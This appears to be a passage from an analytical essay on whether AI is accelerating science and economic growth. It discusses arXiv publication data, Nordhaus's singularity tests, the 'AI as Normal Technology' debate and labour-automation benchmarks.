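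So a flat record in August was a poor guide to October. But lowering the exponent takes a proof, while making a chess program faster takes thousands of test games. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes an observer who had not yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* predicts that AI will change a science less the more that science depends on experiments. On this view, AI research falls between mathematics and the laboratory sciences, because computers can run all of its experiments but the experiments take a lot of computer time.

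### More papers, but not more results

If AI had sped up science in general, we might expect researchers to publish more. In June, Brand (2026) looked for signs of this in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, using data on nearly all arXiv papers from the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000. The number of papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but in most other fields output had only recently begun to grow faster, and only slightly.

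Researchers who were already posting papers before 2020 are now named on noticeably more papers each year. But most of the increase disappears if credit for each paper is divided among its authors. If four people who each write one paper a year alone start adding one another's names to everything, each will have four papers a year, though the group still produces only four. Larger teams had much the same effect in the real data.

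Brand also found no rise in the number of theorems per paper. He then had AI models review 4,800 proofs, reasoning that errors AI can catch should have become rarer if mathematicians were checking their work with AI. The error rate had, if anything, gone up in 2025, and some of the mistakes were in simple algebra.

The study came too early to cover the autumn's results, and it can't detect papers that are more important. Brand thinks the main obstacles are that researchers have limited attention, physical experiments take time, and heavy use of the best models is expensive. He compares this with Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang's research on software, in which AI raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of releases.

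### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

Faster discovery doesn't have to make the economy grow faster. The economist William Nordhaus worked out when it would. In his model the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measured earlier how easily labour could replace experiments. Here it measures how easily computers and software can replace labour and other inputs. If σ is below 1, cheaper computing eventually stops mattering, because the economy runs short of things that computers can't supply. If σ is above 1, production relies more and more on computing, which then helps to produce more computing. The growth rate of the economy approaches

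g = h + c·e^(ht),

where h is the rate at which information technology improves, t is time and c is a constant. The growth rate itself rises exponentially, so output grows double-exponentially and never becomes infinite. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, therefore defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. This is a singularity in the sense of accelerating change, with a number attached.

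He then tested whether the US economy was heading that way.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (σ above 1) | σ close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
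| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets become a larger share of capital | Rising, but far from dominant | Positive |
| Productivity surges outside information technology, where official figures may miss its source | No broad surge | Negative |

Only two tests were positive, and both weakly. When he extended those two trends, growth above 20% a year was at least about a century away. A separate test of consumer spending was also negative, because households were spending a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which slows overall growth a little.

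Figures for 2025 would probably not have changed the overall verdict. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, but the level was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. Labour's share of income in the business sector outside farming fell to a record low of about 54%, which leaves 46% for capital. In Nordhaus's simulations, explosive growth starts when capital's share reaches about 80%. If the share rose at his trend of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach that level in the late 2090s, close to his original estimate of 2100.

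The investment figures looked more dramatic. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4% of the economy. This fits Nordhaus's fifth test. Productivity is the stricter test, because building data centres adds to output as soon as companies pay for them, whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive.

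The estimate of a century has its own weakness, because it extends the trends in straight lines and so assumes no acceleration. In Nordhaus's model, capital's share goes from 40% to 80% when the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises sixfold. If σ is 1.25, the value he used in his simulation, this takes nearly 7,800 times as much effective capital per worker. If σ is 2, it takes only 36 times as much, and if σ is exactly 1, the share never rises. Effective capital that tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate AI software efficiency has done, would grow 7,800-fold in about eight years and 36-fold in a little over three. The economy as a whole would take much longer, because AI is still a small part of the capital stock.

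Past data may also be a poor guide to σ once AI can do whole jobs. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. Economists have mostly estimated σ from technologies that still needed a human operator, so the tests can show that an economic singularity hasn't started but are weak evidence about whether full automation would start one.

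### A normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades, even if the models improve fast. They distinguish three things that move at different speeds: advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. In fields such as medicine, the harm that mistakes can cause slows adoption further.

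They have since clarified the argument more than they have changed it. In a guide published in September 2025, they said that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, since electricity and the internet are also normal technologies. In November 2025 they wrote a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology for the time being, but that a system able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such a system is close and how much institutions could slow its effects.

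Tests on paid work show that the practical use of AI can lag far behind its capabilities while still advancing quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The success rate rose sixfold, partly because of better software around the models, but about five in six projects still failed.

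The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an intelligence explosion needs very little outside adoption. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training. Its staff understand the technology, no regulator has to approve each use, and the company keeps the benefits. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this can speed up a company well before the wider economy changes much. Narayanan and Kapoor did consider AI that improves AI in their 2025 essay, but they expected automation to keep increasing gradually, as it had for years.

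This reply is convincing for the software loop, but it doesn't support the broader claim that technology as a whole is accelerating. AI research could speed up greatly while hospitals and builders carried on much as before. AI companies also depend partly on adoption, because they need paying customers or patient investors to fund their chips.

The reply also assumes that AI can do the research, which benchmark scores alone may not show. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes testing AI more directly by choosing tasks that people regularly do in their jobs, seeing how well AI does them, and tracking its improvement. To demonstrate the method, the author gave the best AI agents of the time tasks from the author's own job.

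Tests of this kind could reveal faults that a benchmark misses, such as a model settling for its first attempt or failing to pick out the most important finding. An automated laboratory with such faults could run many experiments and still choose badly among the results. Repeating the same tasks with later models could show how fast the faults were disappearing.
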